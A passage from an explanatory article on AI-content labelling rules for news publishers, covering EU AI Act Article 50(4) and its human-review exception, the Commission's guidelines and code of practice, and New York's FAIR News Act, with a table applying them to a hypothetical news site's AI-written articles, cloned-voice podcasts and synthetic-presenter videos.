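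In China, the regulator also decides which values a drama may promote. The draft rules banned content that promotes "money worship", for example, and officials can't judge whether a story does that by comparing it with a source. This is censorship, and the early check makes it more effective, because people can argue about a finished series that officials ban but have nothing to see if officials reject the plan. A newsroom's own checkpoint is different because the publisher can overrule it and a competitor can run the story anyway, but a law that required publishers to obtain approval would raise the same objection.

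### The exception in Article 50(4)

The European Union has mostly avoided requiring approval. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of its AI Act has instead required publishers to tell people when certain content comes from AI, except for text that a person has checked.

The article requires publishers to disclose two kinds of content. The first is deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The second is AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Publishers don't have to disclose the text if it has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

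This exception does not extend to synthetic audio or video, because it appears only in the part of the article about text, not the part about deep fakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe text as characters or numbers that people can read, and audio as a signal that people hear. On that reading, a script stops being text in the legal sense once a speech model converts it to audio.

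The definition of a deep fake can also cover a presenter who doesn't exist, because the European Commission includes people who could plausibly exist. It lists realistic AI-generated avatars among its examples. Another example is a newspaper podcast in which AI clones the voices of the regular presenters. The test is whether the content could mislead its audience, so it can count even if nobody intends to deceive. A cartoon presenter would be less likely to count.

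A podcast in a plainly robotic voice might be neither a deep fake nor text, in which case its publisher might not have to label it under Article 50(4) even if no one had checked the script. The guidelines don't cover this case, and whether this gap exists would depend on how courts read the definitions.

Deep fakes in art, satire and fiction need only a lighter form of disclosure, but those in news need the ordinary label. The European Commission wants videos that are both creative and informative to be treated as informative, so a dramatised bulletin about the fraud charge would also need the ordinary label.

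### What counts as human review

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. This must include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It isn't enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy, run an automated review or quickly approve the text without engaging with its content. One example that fails is an article that a second AI system reviews and edits before a person checks its grammar.

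Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. The law firm Stephenson Harwood interprets the guidelines the same way in its summary, *EU AI Act update* (2026).

If the editor with five hours for 100 scripts reviews a sample of ten, only those ten seem to qualify for the exception, because it requires a review of each text. The same applies if she reviews only the scripts a program has flagged. The guidelines set no minimum time, so they don't rule out the one-minute script review in the worked example, but she would have to use that minute to compare the names and figures with the agency report. A program could help by highlighting them, as long as she made the judgement.

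The rules for keeping records are much looser. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives publishers a recognised way to show that they comply. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Other signatories must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and measures they use for review, but they don't have to document individual reviews. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but it could make it hard for a regulator to tell a careful editor from one who approves everything.

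The code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, on which member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance with the Act's mandatory duties. The guidelines aren't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines on July 20 so that companies could read them before the duties began, and left formal adoption until the translations were ready. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) records their publication in the EU's Official Journal on November 12.

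Companies that supply generators have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their output. Those with systems already on the market in August had a grace period, which ended on December 2, 2026. A publisher can't rely on these hidden marks, because the audience has to be able to see or hear the disclosure. Breaking either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

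The rules may also cover a news site outside the EU. The European Commission applies them to publishers elsewhere that expect people in the EU to see the content, and gives posting a deep fake on the open internet as an example.

### New York's bill

New York came closer to requiring a human check. The New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026) announced the bill in February 2026. The version BillTrack50 summarises would have required people to review and approve AI-generated news content before publication.

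The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in June. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), the final version deals only with labels. News organisations would have to label any content accessible in the state that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by AI. BillTrack50 adds that the label would appear at the top of the content or be spoken at the beginning.

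As of July, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on the bill, and she has until December 31 to sign or veto it. If she signs, it will take effect 60 days later, by about March 1, 2027 at the latest.

The bill has drawn free-speech objections even without compulsory review. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that it would force news organisations to use the government's preferred message. He also worries that courts could block the publication of unlabelled material, which might allow political censorship. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, supports the bill because newsrooms can currently change or ignore their own AI guidelines whenever they like.

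The journalism professor Hilke Schellman raises a more practical concern, that nobody knows how much AI use counts as "substantially." Suppose a model writes the health board script and the editor rewrites half of it. Under the EU guidelines, her review could exempt the written version. New York's wording would instead depend on how much of the finished work still came from AI, and with a synthetic voice and presenter, that would probably be most of it.

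### If the editor approves the script but never watches the video

Under EU rules, approving the script can exempt the script but not the video. The table applies the guidelines to several things the news site might publish.

| What the site publishes | What the editor checked | Does it need an AI label in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written article | Facts, against the agency report | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
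| AI-written article | Grammar only | Yes |
| AI-written article that a model rewrote after approval | Facts, before the rewrite | Yes |
| Podcast in a presenter's cloned voice | Facts in the script | Yes |
| Video with a realistic synthetic presenter | Facts in the script | Yes |
| The same video | Facts in the script, then the whole video | Yes |

The last two rows have the same answer, so Article 50(4) gives a publisher no reason to watch the finished video. The article doesn't forbid publishing a video that no one has seen, and the site needs the same label whether or not anyone watches the video first. Human review can remove the need for a label only for text that the site publishes as text.

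When the site publishes each script as an article beside the video, the article keeps its exception only if the editor approves the wording after the last model that can change it. The experiments on chains of models also supported putting the script check there.

Labeling adds some work at the end of the pipeline. Under the code, a video deep fake needs a visible icon or label with the letters "AI" at the beginning, and again at regular intervals where possible. Nothing should cover it. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start. A site that regularly makes such videos must also have a process to verify that the labels are in place. The icon is normally added during compositing, so script approval can't confirm that it is there or that a news ticker isn't hiding it. A program could check both on every video without taking the editor's time.

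Under Clearcast's rules the answer would be different, because an approved script only entitles the agency to go on to the second stage. China's draft likewise separated filing a plan from getting a licence to distribute. Both subject the finished work to review, while the European rules and New York's final bill are about telling the audience where the work came from.

A label also doesn't show that anyone checked the facts. The code says disclosure isn't meant to indicate how trustworthy the content is. If the news site put the caption "Tom Reid, charged with fraud" over Ailsa Buccleuch's photograph, with a clear AI icon in the corner, the bulletin could satisfy Article 50(4) and still accuse the wrong person of a crime. The code also says labelling doesn't exempt publishers from other laws, so she could still sue the site.
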